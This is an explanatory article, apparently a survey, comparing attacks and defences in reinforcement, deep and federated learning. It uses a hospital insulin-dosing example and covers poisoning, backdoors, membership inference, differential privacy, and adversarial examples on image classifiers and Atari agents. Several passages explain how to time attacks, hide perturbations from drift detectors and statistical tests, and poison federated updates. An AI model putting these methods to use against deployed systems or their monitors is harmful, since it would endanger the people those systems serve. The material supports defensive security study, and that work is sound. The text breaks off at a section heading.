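# Security and privacy in reinforcement learning compared with deep learning and federated learning

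## What are reinforcement, deep and federated learning, and where can each be attacked?

In machine learning, programs improve at a task by fitting themselves to data. Deep learning, reinforcement learning and federated learning are three of its main branches. Security researchers often compare them, but the terms describe different aspects of a system, so more than one can apply to the same system. Deep learning uses a particular kind of model, the neural network with many layers. Reinforcement learning deals with a kind of problem in which a program has to choose actions and learn from what follows. Federated learning is a way of arranging data and computation in which many separate machines keep their own data and share only the results of training.

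One system can therefore combine all three. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) applies deep learning to a reinforcement learning problem. It aims to recommend insulin doses with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. *Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines federated and reinforcement learning, as its title indicates. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a survey that compares the security of the three fields, cites a system that uses all three by training a deep reinforcement learner in a federated way across small computers at the edge of a mobile network.

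### What each one optimises

Deep learning in its standard form starts from a fixed dataset of $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong the network's answer is. Training is a search for the weights $w$, the network's adjustable numbers, that make the average loss small:

$$\min_w f(w), \qquad f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; w).$$

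Deep networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent. The program takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on them falls fastest, moves the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats. The dataset exists before training begins, and the network's outputs during training don't change it.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of a list of correct answers. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and finds the environment in a new state. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Lei and colleagues write as a tuple $(S, A, T, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, and $r$ is the reward function. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor $\gamma$,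 where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value.

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value from a state $s$ is the expected discounted return:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right].$$

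The agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes this expectation. In a small problem, it can keep a table with one estimate for each state-action pair; deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The subscript $\pi$ under the expectation is the important difference from the deep learning objective, because the policy affects which states the agent meets and therefore which data it learns from. This is also why one error can compound into later ones. In offline reinforcement learning, however, the agent learns from trajectories that somebody else has already recorded, and it starts to act only after training.

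Federated learning keeps the deep learning objective and regroups the sum. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term while working at Google, with phones in mind. Suppose $K$ clients hold the data, client $k$ has $n_k$ examples, and $F_k(w)$ is the average loss on them. Then

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w).$$

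The federated averaging algorithm works in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights. Each chosen client runs several passes of gradient descent over its own data and returns the updated weights. The server then averages these, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples, and the next round starts from the average. A client with 600 examples that makes five passes in batches of ten takes 300 training steps for every message it sends. Because clients do so much training between messages, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication in experiments than synchronised gradient descent, in which clients report after every step.

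Federated averaging, which averages the clients' whole networks, relies on every client in a round starting from the same model. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by training pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate small datasets. The average of the two networks performed badly when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) still describes federated averaging as the most widely used way of combining updates.

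The original federated learning paper lists clients that "send corrupted updates" among the problems a deployed system must handle, but treats them as out of scope. Defences against such clients came later.

### Kinds of attack

The vocabulary for attacks on all these systems comes from adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) drew up a taxonomy of the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They sort attacks first by whether they happen during training or after deployment.

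In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model, but not the model itself, to cause a mistake. The change is often too small for a person to notice. In one well-known case, a vision system classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs.

In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training data. For a reinforcement learner, "data" has to include rewards and the environment's responses, because the agent learns from those too. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers directly with the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues find model poisoning most often in federated learning, where a client can send the server a malicious update, and in supply chains, where a company uses a model or code that someone else built.

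A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The model otherwise performs normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to catch it. The attacker usually needs access twice, once to plant the behaviour and once to present the trigger.

These categories largely leave out timing within an attack. An attacker who follows a learner over weeks can mount a dynamic attack, adjusting each intervention to the learner's current state or policy.

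Privacy attacks extract information from a model without changing it. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they have the disease. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so one simple method is to measure the model's loss on the record and guess "member" if it falls below a threshold.

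How much an attacker can do depends on what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers have this much knowledge, and researchers mainly assume it to test a defence against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. In reinforcement learning, a black-box attacker can be someone who only watches the agent act. Lei and colleagues describe an attack by Zhao and colleagues in which the attackers knew neither the agent's parameters nor its training method, and worked out what they needed by observing it play a game.

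Differential privacy (DP) is the main formal defence against membership inference and its relatives. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and a randomised computation $M$, for instance a training run with added noise. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

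Adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Vassilev and colleagues interpret $\delta$ as the probability that information leaks by accident. When $\delta = 0$, the guarantee is called "pure" DP. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ mean stronger privacy.

The numbers are easier to grasp from the attacker's side. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) gives the guarantee as a limit on how well anyone can test for a record's presence:

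$$e^{\varepsilon} P_{\mathrm{FA}} + P_{\mathrm{MD}} \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{FA}}$ is the probability of a false alarm, declaring an absent record present, and $P_{\mathrm{MD}}$ is the probability of missing a record that is present. Suppose $\delta = 0$ and the attacker accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can detect at most about 5.5% of true members, barely better than guessing. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is about 14%. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the inequality no longer restricts the attacker, and the same inequality with the two errors exchanged rules out only detection rates above roughly 99%. A claim that a system "uses differential privacy" therefore means very little without the value of $\varepsilon$. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record and whom the user has to trust, and the definition has joint and local variants for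 learners that interact with people.

### One hospital, three systems

Suppose a hospital wants software that recommends insulin doses. The simplest approach is deep learning on a fixed dataset, in which engineers train a neural network on past records, with a patient's readings as the input and the dose a clinician gave as the correct answer.

Someone who can write to the hospital's records before training can poison them, or plant a backdoor that makes the model recommend a wrong dose for some unusual combination of entries. After training, an attacker can target the live readings. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a randomised trial of software that guides insulin doses, staff measured glucose before meals and at bedtime, and the meter's values went automatically into the hospital information system. The trial studied treatment, not security, but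 it shows how short the path can be from a sensor to a recommended dose. Anyone who could alter the values along that path could mount an evasion attack without modifying the model.

The same attacker, or a merely curious one, could try to learn about patients. Membership inference would reveal who was treated, and other attacks can reveal more. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied models that suggest doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's genotype and background. They found that an attacker with the model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers, and they named this attack model inversion.

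The hospital could also treat dosing as a reinforcement learning problem. The review *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* then treats a dose as a step in a long sequence, where each step affects the next, rather than as a one-off event. The state is the patient's current condition and the action is a dose. The reward is a score that the engineers define, perhaps high when glucose stays in a safe range and sharply negative when it drops too low.

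An attacker can target any part of the MDP. In the dosing example, he or she could falsify the reading that serves as the state, change the dose between the software and the pump, or corrupt the reward calculation. Lei and colleagues organise their survey around these elements and stress that an attack on one spreads to the others. Here the attack spreads physically, because a false reading leads to a wrong dose, which changes the patient's real glucose level. The next reading may be accurate, but it reflects that changed level. If the system is still learning, that reading also becomes training data.

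A reinforcement learning agent's decisions also carry information about its reward, which an observer can try to recover from the agent's behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning. For a hospital, the recovered reward might show how the system weighs the danger of low blood sugar against that of high blood sugar. An agent's behaviour can also reveal information about its environment. Lei and colleagues give the example of a robot whose route through a grid lets an observer infer where the obstacles are.

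Hospitals have good reason not to let a learner experiment on patients, and in practice this makes reinforcement learning more like deep learning. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes GLUCOSE, an offline reinforcement learner trained on the records of 5,228 patients. On 920 test patients, its estimated mean reward was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians; on 649 patients in an external validation, it was −0.63, compared with −1.02. During training, an attacker faces a fixed dataset, as in deep learning. The system's decisions affect the patient data it receives only once staff begin to follow its advice. The rewards are estimated from patient records, so an attacker who could alter both the training and the test records might corrupt both the policy and the evidence for its quality.

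In the third version, ten hospitals that cannot share their records use federated averaging to train one model. No central store holds all the records for an outsider to steal. But one of the hospitals, or an intruder in its computers, can now act as a Byzantine client, a participant that may send arbitrary or malicious messages. One extreme contribution can shift a plain average by any amount, and the server cannot inspect the data used to produce that contribution.

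The server receives every hospital's updates, which can reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues noted that if a model's inputs record which words a text contains, an update from one user can reveal exactly which words that user typed. Recovering individual examples from dense networks is harder, they wrote, but still possible. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they write in their introduction to the method that such updates do not reflect private or personal information, and they themselves list gradient leakage among the attacks. The other hospitals are also better placed than an outsider to extract data, since each repeatedly receives the full model. Even if cryptography keeps training strictly confidential, someone who later queries the model may still be able to recover training data, as Vassilev and colleagues point out.

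The ten hospitals could also use federated learning to train a deep reinforcement learner. A false reading at one bedside could then change a dose, which would change the patient's trajectory. That trajectory would enter the hospital's update, which would reach the other nine hospitals.

### The comparison by Lei and colleagues

Lei and colleagues condense their comparison of the three fields into two tables of yes/no entries. One lists the challenges that each field faces.

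| Challenge | Reinforcement learning | Deep learning | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving data privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing model robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Handling distributed data | No | Yes | Yes |

The other lists methods of attack.

| Attack | Reinforcement learning | Deep learning | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
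| Data poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model poisoning | No | No | Yes |
| Membership inference | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No |

"Adversarial attack" here roughly means evasion, although Lei and colleagues also use the term for small perturbations during a reinforcement learner's training. For the rows where all three fields agree, they reason that all three need training data, and so have data to protect and data that an attacker can poison. The "Yes" for robustness leaves out their qualification that reinforcement learning is a dynamic process, which makes both attack and defence more demanding. They also consider dynamic attacks better suited to reinforcement learning, since its policy is usually not fixed. The table has no row for dynamic attacks or for model extraction, the copying of a model through queries, which they discuss under deep learning.

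The survey describes model poisoning and membership inference, both marked "No", as methods that "are hardly used in reinforcement learning". This reflects the literature the survey found. It does not show that the attacks would fail, and the survey reports no experiments in which they did.

The columns also overlap. The deep Q-network of Taku and colleagues belongs under both reinforcement learning and deep learning, so the table gives it both a "No" and a "Yes" for membership inference. If the same network were trained across several hospitals, it would also have two answers for model poisoning. The entries make sense only if each column shows how much taking actions, using a deep network or federating the training adds to a system's exposure, and Lei and colleagues do not present them that way.

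The row on distributed data has a clearer error, because their own text contradicts it. The table has "No" for reinforcement learning and "Yes" for deep learning. But the the accompanying discussion says that federated learning has to reconcile local with global learning, that traditional deep learning "is not concerned about" this, and that reinforcement learning with several agents "has similar problems". Read literally, this reverses both entries, at least in the multi-agent case. Their review of earlier work also supports a "Yes" for reinforcement learning, since it includes a method by Sakuma and colleagues for reinforcement learning on data split between parties, who encrypt their estimates of each action's value so that the estimates can be added without decryption.

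Whether data are distributed depends on who holds them and where the computation runs, and a designer can decide that separately from the choice of model or problem. Engineers routinely spread the training of large networks over many machines, while a single agent in a single environment has no need to. That difference would not justify the table's flat "No" for all of reinforcement learning, and Lei and colleagues do not argue that it does.

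## Why does acting on an environment make a learner harder to defend?

The tables of Lei and colleagues mark "Yes" for reinforcement learning, deep learning and federated learning alike under adversarial attacks, data poisoning and robustness. But reinforcement learning has a weakness that the other two mostly lack, because a learner's mistakes change the inputs it receives next. A self-driving car that takes a wrong turn has to drive on a different road, while an image classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph.

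### Four channels in one loop

An attacker can corrupt an agent's observations, its actions, its rewards or the transitions of the environment. In *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), Gu, Shi and colleagues present a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks in which researchers can disturb any of these. One step of the disturbed loop runs as follows:

$$s_t \;\to\; \tilde{s}_t = D_s(s_t) \;\to\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t) \;\to\; \tilde{a}_t = D_a(a_t) \;\to\; s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde{a}_t).$$

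The true state is $s_t$, but the agent sees the disturbed version $\tilde{s}_t$ and bases its action $a_t$ on that. A further disturbance can change the action to $\tilde{a}_t$ before it takes effect. The environment then moves to a new state according to its transition probabilities $P$, which the attacker may also have altered, and the next step starts from there.

One false observation can therefore have a lasting effect, as in the insulin example, even if the sensor is accurate from then on. A false reward works more slowly because it changes nothing in the world until the agent learns from it. If the agent is still learning, the false reward alters its policy, which then changes its later actions and the states it reaches. An agent whose policy is frozen after training usually ignores rewards.

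Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations or actions of a simulated running robot. Standard algorithms' performance fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the noise appeared only after training. They also used a language model to choose false observations for a four-legged robot, which did more damage than random noise from the same range. Most of these tests disturb one channel at a time, so they show that a single channel is enough to do harm, but not how much the channels amplify each other.

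The delay between cause and effect also makes attacks harder to study. An attack on a classifier succeeds or fails on a single prediction, whereas an attack on an agent may take several steps to show its effect (Wu, Wang et al., 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A defender who examines only the moment when rewards collapse may miss the earlier attack that caused it.

### How errors compound

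The best-known result on compounding errors needs no attacker. It comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's regret can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the one in differential privacy.) If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's, then

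$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make its first mistake. The other comes from the steps after that mistake, because the learner can end up in states that no demonstration covered and may fail for all the remaining steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems do show this quadratic growth.

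Suppose an agent walks 20 steps along a ledge and earns 1 for each safe step. If it slips, it forfeits that step's reward and all later ones. With a 1% chance of slipping at each step, the probability that it is still on the ledge after step $t$ is $0.99^t$, so its expected total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{20} 0.99^t \approx 18.0.$$

On a ledge of 20 steps, the agent loses about 2.0 on average. A classifier with the same 1% error rate would lose 0.2 on 20 separate items worth 1 each. With 40 steps and 40 items, the classifier's loss doubles to 0.4, but the agent's rises to about 7.2.

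These figures assume that errors happen at random, but an attacker can wait for the step where an error does the most damage. The agent loses all 20 points if an attacker forces an error at the first step, but only 1 if the error comes at the last. The classifier loses 1 point whenever the error comes. An agent's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage an attacker can do. One mistake in 20 steps is an error rate of 5%, but the agent can lose anywhere from 5% to 100% of its points. Lei and colleagues list several known methods of attack, including the "strategically-timed attack", which exploits this by selecting the time steps at which to interfere.

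Researchers disagree more about how often the bound matters than about the bound itself. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can beat quadratic growth in error with task length in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) revisits the problem for learners that minimise the log-loss, which penalises them for giving the expert's action a low probability. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, say it found that a longer task may then do no harm at all. This is reassuring when the demonstrations are honest, but it doesn't protect an agent once an attacker can force it to make a mistake.

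Simchowitz and colleagues found a worse problem for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces. Even in a stable system, where small disturbances die out by themselves, a learner restricted to smooth and simple policies can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This happens because the demonstrations it learns from are consistent with two possible systems, and a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. The result also covers offline reinforcement learning.

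### The policy chooses its own data

Ross and colleagues tested imitation learners on two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, extra laps of expert driving did not make an ordinary imitator fall off less often. The laps were all much alike, so the imitator did not learn from them how to recover from its own mistakes. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the imitator did not learn what to do when it was right against one, and it often stayed stuck there.

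The remedy, called DAgger, is to let the learner play, record the situations it gets into, ask the expert what to do in each, and retrain the learner on everything collected so far. This adds data that the expert's own play could not supply. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

An attacker can exploit this dependence in a reinforcement learner. For example, false rewards might teach a delivery robot that a safe corridor is dangerous. The robot then avoids the corridor, so it gathers no experience that would correct the error, even after the attacker has left. Each record it stores from then on is accurate, so checking the new records one by one won't reveal that the corridor is missing from them.

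Sometimes an agent's data contain no evidence of a fault. In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) studied faults in parts of a machine that its current policy does not use, such as a weakened joint in a robot whose present task leaves that joint idle. The agent's trajectories have the same probability distribution with or without the fault, so passive monitoring cannot detect it, however long the monitoring continues. The agent has to try actions that use the suspect part. Nguyen and Huynh propose a method that runs such tests within a limited budget and then selects either a corrected policy or a safe fallback for each possible future task.

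The argument concerns ordinary faults, but it also applies if an attacker caused the change. Probing is also easier for an idle robot than for a system that doses patients, because testing an unusual action on a patient may be dangerous.

### Attack or ordinary change?

Even when a change shows up in the data, the defender has to work out what caused it. Robot joints wear, patients respond differently to the same dose, and other drivers change their habits. A reinforcement learner also causes changes itself, because the states it visits shift whenever its policy improves.

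The problem is older than deep reinforcement learning. Systems that learn from a continuous stream of data often use a drift detector, a program that watches for changes in the data or in the model's error rate. When the detector finds a large enough change, the system replaces its model with one trained on recent data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, pointed out that an attacker can inject data that imitate such a change. The system may then adapt to a false change, or adapt more slowly to a real one. They wrote that existing detectors could not tell real changes from false ones, and they designed a detector that was more robust in their experiments.

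Later work suggests that the difficulty remains. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of connected devices, found no clear overlap between the detector's alarms and the samples whose labels the attacker had flipped, and it warns against treating drift as conclusive proof of poisoning. Attackers can also target the detector itself. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently on the drift detectors used alongside those classifiers, so testing the classifier alone does not show how the two will behave together.

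Many designers of reinforcement learners do not fully allow for changes in the task over time. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, reports that only 30 papers (45.5% of those examined) either had a task that does not change or handled the changes adequately. Another 13 accounted for only some of the changes. The most common omission was the behaviour of other actors. Some papers, for example, trained a defender against an attacker who never changes tactics.

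An attacker can also hide within the environment's ordinary randomness. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two starting states, A and B, which have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. An attacker who always shows the agent the wrong state does the most damage, but the agent then sees A two-thirds of the time and can notice the change over many runs. If the attacker instead lies every time the state is A but only half the time when it is B, the agent still sees A one-third of the time, and no statistical test on the observations can reveal the attack. This hidden attack does only a little less damage. With the rewards in the example, it reduces the agent's average return from 1 to 1/6, while always lying reduces it to 0.

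On standard simulated control tasks, an automated detector caught earlier kinds of attack almost every time but rarely caught attacks trained to stay hidden. Ten human volunteers who watched videos of two of the tasks did no better. Franzmeyer and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how the environment behaves and can practise against the agent's policy, which is a strong assumption for a real system.

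How much the attacker knows turns out to be decisive. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, considered an attacker who first watches a system to learn how it behaves, then takes control of it while feeding the agent invented observations. Their detector checks whether each observed reward, plus the discounted value of the next observed state, agrees on average with the value the agent had expected. It can guarantee to catch the attack without false alarms only if

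$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,\bar{\epsilon}.$$

Here $\bar{\epsilon}$ is an upper limit on the error in the agent's own value estimates, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest shift in expected value, across all states and actions, caused by flaws in the attacker's model. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and value estimates accurate to within 0.1, the guarantee requires this shift to exceed 0.38 for every state and action. If the attacker's model is perfect, the shift is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

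Rani and Franceschetti extend the method to attackers who act only intermittently. But their main guarantee holds in the limit of long observation, and the walk along the ledge may end after one step. The analysis assumes that the true transition probabilities stay fixed. If the environment changed without an attack, the agent's old value estimates would be wrong and could set off the same alarm.

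### When the damage stays small

None of this makes every agent fragile. Ross and colleagues prove another bound, in which $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On the original ledge, even an expert can't help an agent that has fallen, so $u$ is 20. If the agent can instead climb back, losing the reward for the slip and for two more steps, then $u = 3$, and a 1% error rate adds at most $3 \times 20 \times 0.01 = 0.6$ to the total cost. An attacker who forces one slip at the start takes away 3 points instead of 20. To ruin the whole walk, the attacker would have to force seven slips, and each one makes the attack more likely to be noticed.

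Feedback can let an agent recover from an error. If a false reading makes a thermostat run the heating for a minute, the next true reading corrects it. When a model classifies each input separately, no later reading corrects its mistake. But the agent also has to respond correctly to later readings. In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, the system would have stabilized on its own, and after a while doing nothing worked better than any of the policies they had trained. Policies that committed to several actions at a time did better than those that chose one at a time. In theory, demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also prevent errors from building up.

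Some attacks achieve nothing. Lei and colleagues observe that a small change to a state may make the agent choose a different action that earns the same reward, which wastes the attacker's effort. This is true only if the two actions also have the same long-run value. A step towards the edge of the ledge earns the same 1 point as a step along the middle, but it leaves the agent in a worse place for its next step.

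The most important factor is how long it takes to recover from a wrong action relative to the length of the task. An environment is also safer if no single decision determines most of the reward, because the attacker then gains little by waiting. The agent needs accurate feedback before the harm becomes irreversible, and its training must have covered the situations that follow a mistake. Insulin dosing is an intermediate case. Staff can often correct low glucose if they catch it early, but a dose keeps working for hours, and in the hospital trial described earlier, they measured glucose only before meals and at bedtime.

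### Fixed datasets and federated rounds

Engineers who train on a fixed dataset can inspect it first, compare it with an older copy, and retrain if they later find poisoned records. Inspection can miss a careful attack, but the evidence stays in the dataset while they look for it.

Federated learning is closer to reinforcement learning. Training proceeds in rounds, and a malicious client receives the new shared model each time it takes part, so it can adapt its next update. The clients' data also changes, sometimes abruptly and sometimes gradually, as *Shift Happens* (2025) describes. As in reinforcement learning, this makes it hard for the server to distinguish an attack from an ordinary change.

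*SacFL* (2025), a federated method for devices that keep learning new tasks, treats a large drop in performance on earlier tasks as a possible sign of attack. In tests on two image datasets, that performance initially fell by 61% and 70% under a backdoor attack, compared with 22% and 33% when the new task was harmless. *SacFL* therefore sets its alarm at a 40% drop, a threshold that fits these experiments. An attacker who knew the threshold could try to stay below it.

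A reinforcement learner's actions change the environment that produces its data, whereas a federated model normally leaves the source of its data unchanged. Updating a photo classifier, for example, doesn't alter the photographs on people's phones. If the operator discovers a malicious update in round 50, they can restore the model from round 49 and continue training on much the same data. A hospital that uses reinforcement learning to set doses can also restore yesterday's policy, but its patients have already received today's doses, which will affect their next readings.

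The distinction between reinforcement learning and deep or federated learning is not perfectly sharp. A federated keyboard affects its own future training data, because the words it suggests influence what people type. And engineers can restart a reinforcement learner that trains only in a simulator from a clean state whenever they choose.

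## How are trained policies attacked, and which defences hold?

A trained policy still acts on its sensor readings, even though false rewards can no longer corrupt it once training ends. An attacker who controls those readings, or who merely shares an environment with the agent, can make it fail. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, and many defences for policies also come from that work.

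### Adversarial examples in image classification

An adversarial example is the altered input that an attacker uses in an evasion attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap way to produce one. During training, a program computes how the loss changes with the network's weights. The attacker instead computes how the loss changes with the input $x$, and shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

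$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(x, y; w)\right).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. (Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the change, and has nothing to do with privacy or error rates.)

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the method works because networks behave in a largely linear way. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the output shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs. Random noise raises the output about as often as it lowers it, so most of its effect cancels. In their test on handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Training on digits with random noise added barely changed the error rate, which was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on adversarial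 examples cut it to 17.9%.

That network had only learned to resist a one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned adversarial training into a contest with an explicit goal:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; w)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the worst change $\delta$ that alters no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The outer minimisation is the defence, a search for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss on an image is small, no permitted change to that image can fool the network. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back inside the limit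 whenever a step exceeds it. They ran this from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

Their best network classified 46% of test images correctly under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now compares such networks using a fixed set of strong attacks, and usually lets them change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2023 network there with 70.69% accuracy under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks what appears to be the same network fifth, so the best score must be at least that high. After nearly a decade of work on this small benchmark, that network still misclassifies almost three in ten images under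 attack.

Robustness also reduces accuracy when there is no attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with standard ones on unaltered images. The robust networks classified 82–94% correctly, while the median for the ten best standard networks was 99.44%. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but robust networks were still 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate than standard ones of the same architecture. The gap also depends on the attack a network is meant to resist. When that attack was limited by the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, some robust networks matched or beat the standard ones.

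### From photographs to game screens

Deep reinforcement learning agents often take images as input, so the same attack might work on them. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* on four Atari games, with agents trained by three algorithms. A game screen has no correct label, so they treated the policy's preferred action as correct and altered the screen to raise the loss on that action. They then let the policy play ten games with every screen altered.

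In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 of its range cut the agent's score by half or more. Under the linear explanation, such small changes can matter because they add up across the input's 28,224 numbers (four screens of 84 × 84 pixels). In a linear network, changes of 0.001 that all pushed the output the same way would shift it as much as turning 28 average pixels from black to white.

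These changes were so small that an 8-bit image file would round them away. An attacker would therefore need access to the numbers that enter the network, not just to the screen. Huang and colleagues also tried an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. In the table tennis game *Pong*, it drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. An attacker could more plausibly paint something like that on a road.

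The attacker did not need the agent's weights, because alterations that Huang and colleagues computed on one policy also harmed other policies for the same game. The damage was smaller when the other policy was trained with a different algorithm, but it was still large for most games.

Altering every screen wastes effort and makes the attack easier to notice. If the ball in *Pong* is on the far side of the court, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves. The strategically-timed attack, one of those that Lei and colleagues list, comes from Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They used the agent's own confidence to choose the moment. For a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, they computed

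$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

and attacked only when $c(s)$ exceeded a threshold. If the agent gives its favourite action a probability of 0.95 and its least favourite 0.01, then $c = 0.94$, and the choice probably matters. If it rates all actions alike, then $c = 0$ and the attacker waits. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps did on average as much damage as attacking all of them.

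An agent's confidence is only a rough guide to what is at stake, since it can be indifferent between actions because it has misjudged the danger. A quarter of all steps is also a lot of interference. The result shows that attacks on an agent can be sparse but leaves open how sparse the best ones could be.

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer the agent to a particular state. Their program predicted future screens, searched for a sequence of actions that would lead to the target, and altered the current screen so that the agent took the first of those actions. It then planned again from the new screen. For targets less than 40 steps away, this worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in two games with several randomly moving enemies, where the predictions were less accurate. The targets were all states that random sequences of actions had reached, so steering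 an agent to a rare disaster could be harder.

### When the attacker controls what the agent sees

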